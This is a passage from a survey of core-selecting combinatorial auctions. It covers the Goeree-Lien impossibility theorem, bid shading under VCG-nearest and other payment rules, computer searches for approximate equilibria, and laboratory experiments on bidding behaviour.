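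Shading can also put the outcome outside the true core even when the items go to the right bidder. Suppose the items are worth only 30 to L1 and 25 to L2, and they bid 13 and 8. G wins, as it should, but pays only 21 for a pair that the local bidders together value at 55.

### Why no auction always reaches the true core

A different auction might seem able to lead bidders to the true core even though they bid strategically. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, prove that this is impossible unless the VCG outcome is already in the true core. Their theorem covers any way of turning bids into allocations and payments. It assumes that:

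- bidders' private information is independent, so a bidder learns nothing about its rivals from its own values;
- any bidder might turn out to have no value for the items;
- bidders care only about value minus payment;
- a bidder's value for a given allocation is a convex function of its private information (a technical condition).

Suppose an auction has an equilibrium whose outcome is in the true core whatever the bidders' values are. As shown earlier, a core division gives each bidder at most its marginal contribution, which is its VCG payoff. So no bidder gets more in this equilibrium than it would under VCG.

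Outcomes in the true core are efficient, so the items go to the same bidders as under VCG, and a standard result called payoff equivalence applies. A bidder whose value rises slightly could keep bidding as before and gain the extra value whenever it won. In equilibrium, its average payoff must therefore rise with its value at a rate equal to its probability of winning. Suppose each local bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and G's is uniform between 0 and 2. In any efficient auction, a local bidder with value v wins with probability (v + ½)/2, so its average payoff is v(v + 1)/4 plus a constant, whatever the payment rule.

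The constant is the payoff of a bidder with no value for the items, which is zero under VCG. A core payoff can't be negative or exceed the VCG payoff, so the constant is zero in the core too. Each bidder's average payoff is therefore the same as under VCG.

If a payoff is never above the VCG payoff but has the same average, the two must be equal, except perhaps for combinations of values that have zero probability. The supposed auction therefore gives everyone their VCG payoffs. If those payoffs are sometimes outside the true core, no such auction exists.

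In the running example, with values of 48, 40 and 60, the local bidders must pay at least 28 more in total in a core outcome than under VCG. To keep their average payoffs at the level that payoff equivalence requires, the auction would have to give them higher payoffs than VCG does at some other values, which the core never allows.

An efficient auction can raise the same average revenue as VCG and still sometimes produce outcomes outside the core defined by bidders' true values. In a first-price auction of one item between two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 100, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The bidder with the higher value always wins, and average revenue is the same as under VCG. But a winner who values the item at 90 pays 45, even if the loser would have paid 80.

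The theorem also limits what auctions can do when goods are substitutes. Suppose two bidders compete for four identical items, and each values successive units at about 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each should get two units. VCG charges each bidder 3, or 1.5 per unit. A market-clearing price must be at least 2 per unit, because otherwise both would want a third unit. Bidders would earn less at that price than under VCG, so Goeree and Lien conclude that no auction can always produce market-clearing prices in equilibrium.

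### How far the local bidders shade

Goeree and Lien work out how bidders respond to VCG-nearest when values are uniform and independent, as in the example above. G still bids honestly and pays the sum of the local bids if it wins. *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) gives a formula for the local bidders' payments. If they win, each pays the midpoint between its VCG payment and the lower of its own bid and G's bid.

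Now suppose L1 raises its bid b₁ by a small amount ε. This has two effects:

- L1 wins in a few cases where it would have lost. G's bid falls in the relevant gap with probability ε/2. In those cases, L1 pays almost exactly its bid, so it gains v₁ − b₁. The average gain is ½ε(v₁ − b₁).
- L1 pays ½ε more whenever it would have won anyway and G's bid is above b₁. This requires G's bid to lie between b₁ and b₁ + b₂, which on average has probability ½E(b₂), where E(b₂) is L2's average bid. The average cost is ¼εE(b₂).

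At the best bid, the gain and the cost are equal:

v₁ − b₁ = ½E(b₂).

So L1 shades by half of what it expects L2 to bid on average, whatever L1's own value is. Call this amount α. A bidder whose value is below α bids zero, so the average bid is ½(1 − α)². In a symmetric equilibrium, α is half of that:

α = ¼(1 − α)², which gives α = 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17.

If local values run from 0 to 100 and G's from 0 to 200, each local bidder therefore shades its bid by about 17. L1 bids 31 and L2 bids 23, so G wins even though the local bidders together value the items at 28 more than G does. If both had bid their true values, they would have won with a surplus of 14 each.

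The local bidders free-ride on each other. A higher bid from L2 makes L1 more likely to win and moves more of the joint payment onto L2, so L1 wants to bid low while L2 bids high, and L2 wants the reverse. Auction theorists call this the threshold problem because the local bidders have to reach a total together.

Compared with VCG, Goeree and Lien find that VCG-nearest achieves 98 per cent of the total value on average and 91 per cent of the revenue. It also ends up further from the true core, at 126 per cent of the VCG distance. (They measure distance by squaring the shortfall of every coalition, averaging the total over possible values and taking the square root.) The equilibrium bids show where these differences come from, with local values again running up to 100:

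| | VCG | VCG-nearest |
|---|---|---|
| How often G wins | 50% | 66% |
| Average price when G wins | 83 | 58 |
| Average total price when the local bidders win | 33 | 45 |
| Average revenue | 58 | 53 |
| How often the wrong side wins | 0% | 16% |

When the local bidders win under VCG-nearest, they together pay G's full value, so the outcome is in the true core, as intended. But the local bidders' shading also lowers the price G pays when it wins, and the seller loses more from this than it gains from the local bidders. Whenever G wins, it pays the sum of the shaded bids. The local bidders would have paid more than that, so the outcome is outside the true core. Under VCG, outcomes are in the true core when G wins and usually outside it when the local bidders win.

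The wrong side wins about one auction in six, but the 98 per cent figure makes this misallocation look small because most mistakes happen when the two sides' values are close.

These numbers apply to one set of beliefs. If G's value is uniform, each local bidder shades its bid by half the other's average bid, whatever the distribution of local values. For some of those distributions, VCG-nearest does worse than in the uniform case. If G's value is not uniform, the bidding formula is more complicated, but the local bidders still free-ride. Goeree and Lien accept that VCG-nearest may outperform VCG in other settings.

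### Whose objections matter

Day and Milgrom reply that a seller needs an outcome that is stable against the offers it actually received. When L1 bids 31 and L2 bids 23, neither can complain afterward that the seller turned down a better offer. Prasad and colleagues likewise note that the reported core is useful to regulators because bidders have no meaningful complaint based on their bids. Under VCG, by contrast, G can point out that it bid 60 for items the seller sold for 32.

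Goeree and Lien worry that a seller who understands the equilibrium can infer from bids of 31 and 23 that the items are worth 48 and 40 to the local bidders. The seller then has a reason to cancel the sale to G and negotiate with the local bidders instead. How much this matters depends on whether the seller can go back on the result. A private seller who can may be tempted to renegotiate, while a government bound by published rules is more likely to face challenges based on the bids.

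### When local values are correlated

Goeree and Lien's theorem and example both assume independent values. Ausubel and Baranov think this is unrealistic for spectrum auctions, since two local bidders might be firms that plan to use the same technology in different regions. In their model, the local bidders have identical values with probability γ and independent values otherwise, and neither knows which is the case. G's value is always independent of theirs.

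The argument about raising a bid slightly still works, but L1's expectation of L2's bid now depends on L1's own value. If their values are always identical, L1 expects L2 to bid the same amount. Under VCG-nearest, L1 then shades its bid by half of L2's bid, which gives b = v − b/2, so each bids two thirds of its value.

Under the nearest-bid rule, an extra unit in L1's bid usually raises its payment by half a unit when the local bidders win, even if L1 could have beaten G alone. L1 therefore has a stronger reason to shade its bid, and when the local bidders have identical values, each bids half its value.

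Under the proxy rule, the local bidders split G's bid equally unless one of them bid less than half of it, in which case that bidder pays its own bid. With independent values, a low-value bidder often pays its own bid, so it shades heavily or bids zero. A high-value bidder usually pays an amount that doesn't depend on its bid, so it bids close to its true value. If the local bidders have identical values and bid the same amount, they win only if each bids at least half of G's bid. Each then pays half of G's bid, so neither has a reason to shade.

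The table shows the equilibrium bids that Ausubel and Baranov derive for uniform values, and the revenue those bids produce as a percentage of VCG revenue in the same setting:

| Rule | Bid, independent values | Bid, identical values | Revenue, independent | Revenue, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0 up to v = 0.37, then 1 + ln v | v | 92% | 133% |
| VCG-nearest | 0 up to v = 0.17, then v − 0.17 | 2v/3 | 91% | 104% |
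| Nearest-bid | ln 2 − ln(2 − v) | v/2 | 86% | 83% |

With identical values, the proxy rule is efficient, reaches the true core and raises a third more revenue than VCG. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the values are no longer independent. Part of the proxy rule's revenue advantage comes from a fall in average VCG revenue, from 58 to 50 on the scale used above.

Correlation makes nearest-bid perform worse. Under VCG-nearest, it leads low-value bidders to shade less and high-value bidders to shade more, but the rule performs about equally well at all levels of correlation. Ausubel and Baranov suggest this might appeal to a seller who wants stable results, though in their model the proxy rule does best among the core-selecting rules they study.

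The distribution of local bidders' values also affects which rule raises more revenue. If these values tend to be high (with a cumulative distribution of v² instead of v), the proxy rule raises more revenue than VCG even when values are independent. If they tend to be low, VCG's revenue advantage grows.

The result for identical values also depends on both local bidders using the same strategy. In another equilibrium of the proxy rule, L1 bids its value and L2 bids zero. L1 then has to outbid G on its own, and L2 gains nothing by bidding more. Revenue in this equilibrium is 83 per cent of VCG revenue, compared with 133 per cent when both local bidders use the same strategy.

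### Bidding more than the items are worth

In all these calculations, each local bidder can bid only for the item it wants. Beck (2013), in *Essays on core-selecting auctions*, considers such restrictions arbitrary because they rule out overbidding by assumption.

L2 could use this option under VCG-nearest. Suppose everyone else in the running example bids honestly, and L2 adds a bid of 70 for the pair, although item A is worthless to it. L1 and L2 still win one item each, because their bids total 88. But if L1 were absent, the best allocation would now be worth 70 instead of 60, so L1's VCG payment rises from 20 to 30. L2's VCG payment is still 12. The two must still pay 60 in total, which is 18 more than their combined VCG payments. Splitting the 18 equally means L1 pays 39 and L2 pays 21. The extra bid, which L2 expects to lose, cuts its payment from 26 to 21.

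L2 risks winning with this bid. If L1 had bid less than 30, L2 would have won the pair and paid 60 for items worth 40 to it.

Ott and Beck allow bids on every package and find equilibria that differ considerably from those with shading alone. In a simple setting with independent private values, bidders under certain minimum-revenue rules shade some bids and inflate others. On average, these equilibria are more efficient than those without overbidding and raise more revenue than VCG. The finding that VCG-nearest raises 9 per cent less revenue than VCG therefore depends partly on which bids the model allows.

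In a second setting that Ott and Beck study, at least one bidder overbids in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium without dominated strategies, and nobody shades its bid on a package it wins. Overbidding removes the threshold problem, and the outcome is efficient and in the true core. If this setting met all of Goeree and Lien's assumptions, payoffs would have to equal VCG payoffs. Overbidding can therefore help in some settings, but it is not a general way around Goeree and Lien's theorem.

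### Payments that fall when a bid rises

L2's bid for the pair lowered its payment because VCG-nearest is not a non-decreasing rule. Under a non-decreasing rule, a bidder who raises a bid never pays less unless the allocation changes. Bosshard, Wang and Seuken (2018), in *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, use a similar example to prove that VCG-nearest lacks this property. In their example, a winner raises a losing bid for a pair from 5 to 7 and its payment falls from 3 to 2.5. They add that such bids could help bidders get around activity rules, which require bidders in multi-round auctions to keep their demand consistent as prices rise. A bidder could bid high on a large package without expecting to pay more for the small one it wins.

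A winner can even pay less by raising its bid for the item it wins. In another of their examples, six bidders win one item each, and five losing bids for groups of three items set the core bounds. When the third winner raises its bid from 4 to 5, its payment falls from about 3.08 to 3.00. The higher bid lowers the first winner's VCG payment from 2 to 1, and the rule keeps payments close to the VCG payments. The total payment stays at 9.5, but the bounds allow the winners' payments to change only in fixed proportions, so the third winner's payment falls along with the first winner's.

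This second problem is harder to produce. According to *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, VCG-nearest is non-decreasing when each bidder wants only one package and a single bound on a group of winners determines the core. The local-local-global model meets these conditions because its only relevant bound requires L1 and L2 together to pay at least G's bid.

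Other core-selecting rules avoid some of these problems. First-price payments never fall when a bid rises. Bosshard and colleagues originally claimed the same for the proxy and proportional rules but later withdrew the proof. Payments under both rules are non-decreasing if every bidder wants a single package, but they can fall as a bid rises if bidders compete for several.

### When the auctioneer knows something about values

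Goeree and Lien's proof relies on the assumption that any bidder might value the items at zero, which fixes the constant in the average payoff at zero. Prasad and colleagues drop this assumption and replace the absent bidder in the VCG formula with the weakest bidder consistent with what the auctioneer knows.

In the earlier example, the auctioneer knew that each local bidder valued its item at 30 or more and charged both of them 30, which put the outcome in the core. If L1's value were 30, its VCG payoff would be 10, and the auctioneer could reduce that payoff to zero with L1 still willing to take part. L1's true value is 48, so subtracting the same 10 leaves it a payoff of 18 instead of 28. The amount subtracted depends only on the others' bids and on what the auctioneer already knew, so L1 still has no reason to misreport.

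Prasad and colleagues prove that these weakest-type payments replace VCG payments in the impossibility theorem, provided the set of possible values is closed and convex. They are the highest payments that any efficient auction can charge if honesty is a dominant strategy and no honest bidder loses money. If they are outside the core, every core outcome charges some bidder more than their weakest-type payment, so no truthful core-selecting auction exists. If they are inside the core, at least one such auction exists, and there may be infinitely many because the auctioneer can sometimes charge less and still satisfy the core bounds.

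Prasad and colleagues tested how much information the auctioneer would need by generating auctions with 64 or 128 items and 250 to 1,000 bids. They gave the auctioneer between 1 and 16 random facts about each bidder. Each fact was a lower bound on a weighted sum of some of the bidder's values. The bound was a fraction of the sum's true size, drawn at random between one half and one.

This information rarely made truthful core outcomes possible where VCG had failed to produce them. In 2 per cent of auctions with one fact per bidder, the weakest-type payments were in the core but the VCG payments were not. With 16 facts per bidder, this happened in 4.2 per cent of auctions.

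The information was more useful for reducing the incentive to misreport. When weakest-type payments are too low to be in the core, and the auctioneer charges the lowest core payments above them, the bidders' largest possible gains from misreporting add up to the total charged minus the total of the weakest-type payments. This sum was much smaller than under ordinary minimum-revenue rules, and it fell as the number of facts rose. Revenue also increased, and with 16 facts per bidder the new rules closed nearly half the gap between minimum core revenue and the total value of the allocation.

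The new rules can also raise revenue when core selection alone cannot. In 7.5 per cent of the generated auctions, VCG payments were zero and already in the core, so ordinary minimum-revenue rules collected nothing either. Beck finds a similar weakness in theory when goods are neither substitutes nor complements for any bidder. Weakest-type payments can be positive in such auctions because they do not depend on competition from other bidders.

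These experiments assume that everything the auctioneer believes is true. If item A were worth only 25 to L1 but the auctioneer were sure it was worth at least 30, L1 could win and be charged 30. Prasad and colleagues leave small errors in the auctioneer's information to future work. They also measure incentives by the largest possible gain from misreporting, and have not worked out how bidders would behave in equilibrium when the weakest-type payments are outside the core.

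## Equilibria found by computer search

Goeree and Lien could solve VCG-nearest by hand because the local-local-global model reduces the problem to one number, the amount by which each local bidder shades. When bidders want several packages, a strategy must turn several values into several bids, and the equilibrium conditions become differential equations that nobody has solved. In most package auctions, economists do not know whether an equilibrium exists.

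Researchers look for approximate equilibria. In an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no bidder, whatever its value for the goods, can raise its average payoff by more than ε by changing its bid. Any set of strategies meets this definition for some ε, so a computer can start with any strategies and try to adjust them to make ε smaller.

### Iterated best replies

Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, describe a solver that starts with everyone bidding honestly and then repeats these steps:

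1. Choose a grid of possible values for each bidder.
2. At each value, try different bids and estimate the average payoff from each by running the auction against thousands of simulated rival bids. Keep the best one.
3. Connect the best bids with straight lines, which gives a bid for every value between the grid points.
4. Move the bidder's current strategy part of the way towards this best reply.

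The search stops when the best replies gain almost nothing.

In the uniform example, local values run up to 100 and G's up to 200, and L1's best reply is to shade by half of L2's average bid. If L2 bids honestly, its average bid is 50, so L1 shades by 25. If both shade by 25, the average bid drops to 28 and the best reply is to shade by only 14. The next rounds give 18.5, 16.6 and 17.4, approaching the exact answer of about 17.2. Because each full step overshoots, the solver moves only part of the way.

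Bosshard and colleagues tested the solver on 16 versions of the local-local-global model with known equilibria. It took a median of 107 seconds, and its bids were always within 0.4 of the correct ones on the scale above. One early mismatch came from a mistake in Ausubel and Baranov's formula, which they corrected. In *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to bid against each other, and also recovered the known equilibria of three core-selecting rules.

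### What the bound guarantees

A solver can easily report an ε that is too small. For example, a solver that allows bidders to bid only zero will find an "equilibrium" with ε = 0, because no bidder has an alternative. Bosshard and colleagues call this false precision. They avoid it by checking the final strategies separately, without the shortcuts that speed up the search.

The check has to cover every possible value, but a computer can test only a grid of them. For a fixed bid, a bidder's average payoff rises in a straight line with its value, at a rate equal to its probability of winning. The best payoff available at each value is the highest of these lines, so it curves upwards and, between two neighbouring grid points, lies on or below the straight line that joins its ends. Before the check, the solver adjusts the strategies so that a bidder makes the same bid throughout each interval,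 which makes its actual payoff a straight line too. The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end of the interval, so a bidder's gain from changing its bid anywhere in the interval is at most the larger of the gains at the two grid points.

This argument fails if a bidder's value carries information about its rivals' values, because the probability of winning with a given bid then changes with the bidder's value. For correlated values, the solver only estimates ε on a dense grid. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, add that the bound leaves out errors from the simulations and from the search for best replies, and they derive guarantees that include both. These guarantees also cover correlated values, but in that case they limit only a bidder's average gain across its possible values.

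Even a correct bound does not show that the bids are close to those in an exact equilibrium, because payoffs are quite flat near the best reply. In the uniform example, L1's equilibrium shading is only 17, yet L1 could bid about 6 too much or too little and lose only 0.1 on average. Small differences between payment rules therefore deserve some caution.

### A search over 366 rules

Bünz and colleagues used this solver to look for rules that outperform VCG-nearest. In their formula, described earlier, a reference point, a set of weights and an exponent define each rule. They combined:

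- six reference points: zero, the bids, the VCG payments, the Shapley payments, and mirror images of the bids and the Shapley payments across the minimum-revenue core;
- eleven weights: equal weights, the bid, the VCG payment, the VCG payoff, the Shapley payment, the Shapley payoff, and the reciprocals of the last five;
- six exponents, from 0.5 to 10.

The exponent has no effect on equal weights, so there are 366 different rules. Bünz and colleagues solved for their equilibria in 29 variants of the local-local-global model, which differ in the distribution of values and the correlation between bidders. They could test only a few rules in two other settings with six bidders.

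Efficiency is the average value of the allocation divided by the highest possible average, and revenue is measured as a share of what VCG would raise. The incentive measure is the root-mean-square distance between each bidder's equilibrium bids and its values, summed over all bidders. For VCG-nearest in the uniform case, the solver gives the same 98 per cent efficiency and 91 per cent revenue that Goeree and Lien derived.

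The table shows how much some of the best rules improved on VCG-nearest, in relative terms:

| Setting | Rule | Efficiency | Revenue | Reduction in distance from honest bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform values | Shapley reference, VCG-payoff weights, exponent 10 | 0.29% | 1.43% | 2.7% |
| High, correlated local values | Bid reference, Shapley-payoff weights, exponent 2 | 3.99% | 10.02% | 47.2% |
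| Average of all 29 variants | Zero reference, VCG-payoff weights, exponent 0.5 | 0.92% | 6.57% | 17.2% |

In the uniform case, no rule beat the one in the table on efficiency or revenue, but that rule raised only about 92.6 per cent of VCG revenue. The second row shows the largest efficiency gain in any single setting. A 4 per cent gain would be worth a lot in a spectrum auction, but an auctioneer would need to know that its bidders resembled those in that setting.

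For auctioneers who lack this knowledge, Bünz and colleagues ranked the rules by their average improvement over all 29 variants. The top 20 had better averages than VCG-nearest on all three measures, and seven of them beat it on every measure in every variant. The ranking gives equal weight to the percentage changes in the three measures, so incentives affect it most. The top rule's average score of 8.22 per cent comes mostly from more honest bidding, and its efficiency gain is less than 1 per cent.

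### Why rules that favour high bidders do well

The best rules give high-value bidders less reason to shade than VCG-nearest does, and Bünz and colleagues call them "large-style" rules. With bids of 48, 40 and 60, they usually charge L1 less than VCG-nearest would and L2 more:

| Rule | L1 pays | L2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| VCG-nearest | 34 | 26 |
| VCG reference, weights of 1/bid | 32.73 | 27.27 |
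| Zero reference, equal weights | 30 | 30 |
| VCG reference, bid weights, exponent 5 | 40 | 20 |

The first two alternatives to VCG-nearest were among the top 20. The last rule was one of the worst, with an average score 29 per cent below that of VCG-nearest.

When the weights fall as bids rise, a high bidder pays close to its VCG payment, which its own bid cannot change. A bidder with a high value expects to be the higher local bidder most of the time, so it bids close to its true value. The worst rule instead adds most of the extra payment to the high bidder's bill.

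Bünz and colleagues suggest that this matters for efficiency because the local bidders are more likely to be the rightful winners when their values are high. That cannot be the whole explanation when G's value is uniform, because a given total amount of shading then loses the same value on average whether the local values are high or low. But a bidder cannot shade by more than its value, so shifting the incentive to shade onto low-value bidders may still limit the loss.

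Rules based on the Shapley value follow the same pattern. A winner's payment usually depends less on its own bid under Shapley-nearest than under VCG-nearest, but Bosshard and Seuken show that this advantage disappears for low bids. If L1 bids 20 and L2 bids 50 against G's 60, L1 pays its full bid and would save one unit by bidding one unit less.

Their analysis covers only small changes in bids, but the equilibrium results also favour Shapley payments. All seven rules that beat VCG-nearest everywhere use Shapley payments, or their mirror image, as the reference point. But Shapley-nearest with equal weights is not in the top 20, so the reference point alone does not explain these rules' success. How well one part of a rule works depends on the others. For example, bid weights work badly with a VCG reference, but a dampened version of them works well with a zero reference.

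The scores leave out two drawbacks of Large-style rules. Small bidders pay more, which some participants may consider unfair. The rules may also have equilibria that the solver misses, because it only looks for those in which the local bidders use the same strategy. In the local-local-global model, the rule with a zero reference and equal weights is the proxy rule, which also has the low-revenue equilibrium described earlier, where one local bidder bids zero.

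### Six bidders and eight items

The larger test has eight items arranged in a circle. Each of four local bidders wants one of two overlapping pairs, such as AB or BC. Each of two global bidders wants one of two halves of the circle, such as ABCD or EFGH. With uniform values, VCG-nearest is 99.7 per cent efficient and raises 108 per cent of VCG revenue. The revenue shortfall in the three-bidder uniform case therefore does not occur in every larger auction.

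Most bids in this equilibrium are close to honest, but the global bidders exaggerate. A global bidder that values ABCD highly and EFGH much less bids more than its value for EFGH. It expects this bid to lose, but the bid shifts more of the joint payment onto the winning local bidders, as L2's bid for the pair did earlier. Unlike L2, which had no use for the pair as a whole, the global bidders exaggerate their values for packages they want.

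Uniform values left little room for improvement, so Bünz and colleagues compared rules in a setting where local values are usually high. VCG-nearest was 97.1 per cent efficient there and raised 137 per cent of VCG revenue. All seven alternatives they chose from the earlier results did better overall. The best rule, which used a zero reference and equal weights, increased efficiency by 2.1 per cent and revenue by 4.0 per cent. Weights based on reserve prices, as in Canada's auction, made almost no difference, though every item had the same reserve price. First-price payments lowered efficiency by 2.7 per cent and revenue by 12.7 per cent compared with VCG-nearest.

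The test left out the Shapley-based rules because Shapley values take too long to compute in larger auctions. The seven rules that outperformed VCG-nearest in every comparison have therefore been compared with it only in auctions with three bidders. Even without Shapley values, each rule took an average of five days on a computing cluster. Heidekrüger and colleagues found approximate equilibria for six bidders much faster under first-price payments, in 81 minutes on one graphics processor, but they considered auctions as large as real spectrum sales too large for the hardware of the time.

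These computations also assume that every bidder knows the distribution of its rivals' values and responds optimally. If a computer cluster needs days to find the equilibrium, bidders may well not find it. The rankings are therefore better evidence of the incentives a rule creates than of what people will bid.

### Bids for items nobody wants

The solver's guarantee covers only the bids that the solver allows. In these experiments, bidders choose how much to bid but can bid only for packages in which they want every item. *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* calls this restriction simple bidding and proves that it can rule out every true equilibrium under both first-price and VCG-nearest payments.

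One of its examples uses VCG-nearest. Values are scaled so that G is known to value the pair at 100. L1 values item A at 120 or nothing, and L2 values item B at 80 or nothing. The local bidders' values are independent, with each case equally likely, and ties go to the local bidders. With simple bids, each local bidder bids 50 when its value is high, so they win only if both values are high. When L1's value is high, it therefore makes a profit of 70 half of the time, or 35 on average.

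L1 can do better by adding a bid of 100 for the pair, even though item B is worthless to it. If L2 bids 50, the two local bidders still win one item each and pay 50 each. If L2 bids nothing, L1 wins the pair for 100 and makes 20, which raises its average payoff to 45. Bidding 100 for item A alone would also win every time, but L1 would then pay 75 instead of 50 when L2 bids 50. The bid for the pair avoids this extra payment because it wins only when L2 bids nothing.

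The proof covers a class of local-local-global auctions in which G's value is fixed, L1's value can be higher than G's, and L2's can be close to zero. For VCG-nearest, it also assumes that G bids honestly and that L2's value is always below G's. In every equilibrium of these auctions, at least one local bidder sometimes bids on an item it does not want. A solver restricted to simple bids could report a tiny ε even when a bidder could gain a lot by changing its strategy.

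In the worst case, a bidder who wants a single item may need to bid on a number of packages that doubles with each item added to the auction, and the advantage over simple bidding grows at the same rate. The proof relies on contrived rival bids, however, and spectrum auctions often limit each bidder to about 500 package bids. The extra bids can also help the auctioneer. In the example with L1 and L2, simple bidding allocates the items inefficiently a quarter of the time, while L1's extra bid makes the outcome efficient and raises revenue.

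## Laboratory experiments

To see whether people bid as these equilibria predict, experimenters recruit participants, usually students, to bid for imaginary items. The experimenter privately tells each participant what the items are worth to them, then pays them the difference between that value and the price. Because the experimenter assigns the values, he or she can work out the efficient allocation and the true core afterwards, which nobody has the information to do in a real auction.

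### Revenue and efficiency with two items

Marszalec tested the local-local-global model in an experiment with students at Oxford. The local bidders' values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and the global bidder's values between 0 and 200. Each of the four sessions had 18 to 30 participants, and every participant played under VCG, first-price, VCG-nearest and the three-quarters reference rule. For each rule, they read the instructions, took a test, practised twice and then played ten rounds for money. Groups and roles changed at random every round, and participants could not communicate. In two sessions they could bid anything from 0 to 200, and in the other two they could not bid more than their value. Marszalec tested the reference rule with equal shares in separate sessions.

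The averages over 140 auctions per rule without the cap, and 160 with it, were:

| Rule | Revenue, no cap | Efficiency, no cap | Revenue, capped | Efficiency, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 67.6 | 88.9% | 56.6 | 99.2% |
| First-price | 91.5 | 97.5% | 97.9 | 98.6% |
| VCG-nearest | 68.2 | 97.7% | 62.7 | 99.5% |
| Reference rule, three quarters | 71.1 | 95.1% | 59.6 | 99.5% |
| Reference rule, one half | 77.0 | 94.9% | – | – |

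The first-price rule raised significantly more revenue than every other rule, with or without the cap. Revenue did not differ significantly among the other rules. Without the cap, VCG was significantly less efficient than every rule except the reference rule with equal shares.

In equilibrium, VCG should have had the highest revenue and efficiency, followed by first-price and then the core-selecting rules. With the cap, VCG revenue was close to 58, the average under honest bidding. The core-selecting rules did better than predicted. Marszalec's version of VCG-nearest is equivalent to the nearest-bid rule because it allows negative VCG reference payments. Ausubel and Baranov's equilibrium for that rule implies revenue of about 50, well below what the participants paid.

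Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Marszalec ran the three-quarters reference rule again in the separate sessions, with values drawn the same way, and average revenue was 62.6 instead of 71.1. That gap of 8.5 is almost as large as the biggest revenue difference among the four rules other than first-price. First-price's lead of 23 over VCG-nearest is much larger.

### Bidding above value under VCG

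Without the cap, 166 of the 280 local bids under VCG were above the bidder's value, 101 of them by more than 30. As a result, the local bidders won 67 per cent of the VCG auctions, when honest bidding would have given them 52 per cent. Under VCG-nearest, 67 bids were above value, 12 of them by more than 30. Under first-price, 7 bids were above value, none of them by more than 30.

Marszalec thinks the local bidders were trying to collude. Under VCG, if both bid 200, they are sure to win and pay nothing. Pairs managed this in only 5 of the 140 auctions, but when they did, they earned 110 between them, compared with an average of 54. Overbidding was also less costly than under the other rules. Local bidders who bid more than 50 above their value on average still made a profit of 3.7 under VCG but lost 32.4 under VCG-nearest.

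Global bidders also overbid under VCG, although they had no partner to collude with and honesty was their dominant strategy. Their median bid was 136, while their median value was 92. Inexperience may be part of the reason, because VCG came first in every session. Global bidders face the same pricing under VCG-nearest, which participants played later, and their median bid there was 100, with a median value of 98.5. Participants also had some protection against losses, because Marszalec paid them for two randomly chosen rounds under each rule and counted a negative total as zero.

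Overbidding did not increase local bidders' profits. Marszalec calculated what would have happened if one local bidder had bid honestly and all other bids had stayed the same. That bidder would have won 56 per cent of the time instead of 67, but its median profit when it won would have risen from 31 to 40.5.

### How bids compared with equilibrium

Participants understood the broad incentives. Local bidders bid most under VCG and least under first-price, with the core-selecting rules in between. But they usually bid much more than they would in equilibrium:

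| Rule | Median local bid | Median equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 80 | 48 |
| First-price | 31.5 | 18.3 |
| VCG-nearest | 48.5 | 30.8 |
| Reference rule, one half | 45 | 2.9 |
| Reference rule, three quarters: L1 | 50 | 32.7 |
| Reference rule, three quarters: L2 | 45.5 | 48.5 |

The largest gap is under the reference rule with equal shares, where local bidders with low values should bid zero and free-ride. Across all the rules, theory predicted 100 bids of exactly zero. Participants made 38, and only 3 of those came from bidders who should have bid zero. That people free-rode less than predicted matters because this kind of free-riding is the main reason core-selecting rules do badly in the theory with independent values.

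Participants did not simply bid their true values under the core-selecting rules either, though some supporters of these rules had hoped they would. They also did not respond optimally to how their rivals actually bid. Under the first-price rule, a global bidder who switched to its equilibrium strategy would have won 28 per cent of auctions instead of 53, but its median profit when it won would have risen from 25 to 73. A local bidder who switched would have won 38 per cent of the time instead of 47, but its median profit when it won would have roughly doubled.

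The first-price auction's high revenue therefore depended on bidders passing up profits. With more than ten rounds of practice, they might learn to bid further below their values, which would shrink the seller's advantage. The auction's efficiency may be more robust. Local and global bidders both bid more than predicted, so the local bidders still won about as often as in equilibrium.

Participants also responded little to how the reference rule split the payment. A local bidder's equilibrium bid depends on its share, but changing L1's share from one half to three quarters had no significant effect on local bids. The only sign of a response was that L2 bid a smaller fraction of its value when its values ran only up to 50 and its share was one half than it did in the other settings.

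### Stability under core-selecting rules

*The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions* (Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott, 2018) also compared VCG with core-selecting auctions, with results more favourable to the latter. The two produced efficient allocations about equally often, but core-selecting auctions reached the core more often and raised more revenue. They did so especially when values were private and independent, although theory does not predict these advantages in that case.

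Heczko and colleagues attribute the difference to how participants bid. Their core-selecting auctions gave participants incentives to bid above their values and, under some conditions, below them. Participants responded to both incentives, but less strongly than predicted.

A weak response can change the result. In the running example, L1 and L2 lose under VCG-nearest if they each shade by 17. If they each shade by only 10, their bids total 68, so they win and pay 60 in total, which puts the outcome in the true core.

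Marszalec's sessions with capped bids come closer to these findings. With the cap, VCG was about as efficient as the core-selecting rules, which raised 3 to 6 more in revenue, though the difference was not significant. Without the cap, very high local bids made VCG less efficient by giving the items to the wrong bidders. They also raised the price G paid whenever it won, and average VCG revenue rose from 56.6 to 67.6, almost level with VCG-nearest. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because Marszalec's participants overbid heavily under VCG.

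The studies also measure efficiency differently. Heczko and colleagues count how often the allocation is efficient, while Marszalec averages the share of the possible value achieved, so a few very bad allocations lower Marszalec's figures more. Marszalec's participants could bid only for the package they wanted, so they had no reason to bid above value in the core-selecting auctions.

Other evidence also favours core-selecting auctions over VCG. Kazumori's *Core-Selecting Auctions* tested VCG against the clock-proxy auction, which starts with rising prices and ends with proxy bidding. According to Marszalec, the clock-proxy auction performed better, and in a later sealed-bid experiment Kazumori found the proxy auction raised more revenue than VCG.

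### Choosing which packages to bid for

Marszalec's participants had only one package to bid for. With six items there are 63 possible packages, so bidders have to decide which are worth the effort of bidding on. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2010) studied these choices with students at Ohio State University, who attended a training session and then two sessions of auctions. Each auction had four or six items, two local bidders who wanted different halves of them, and a global bidder who wanted them all. Adjacent items were worth more together.

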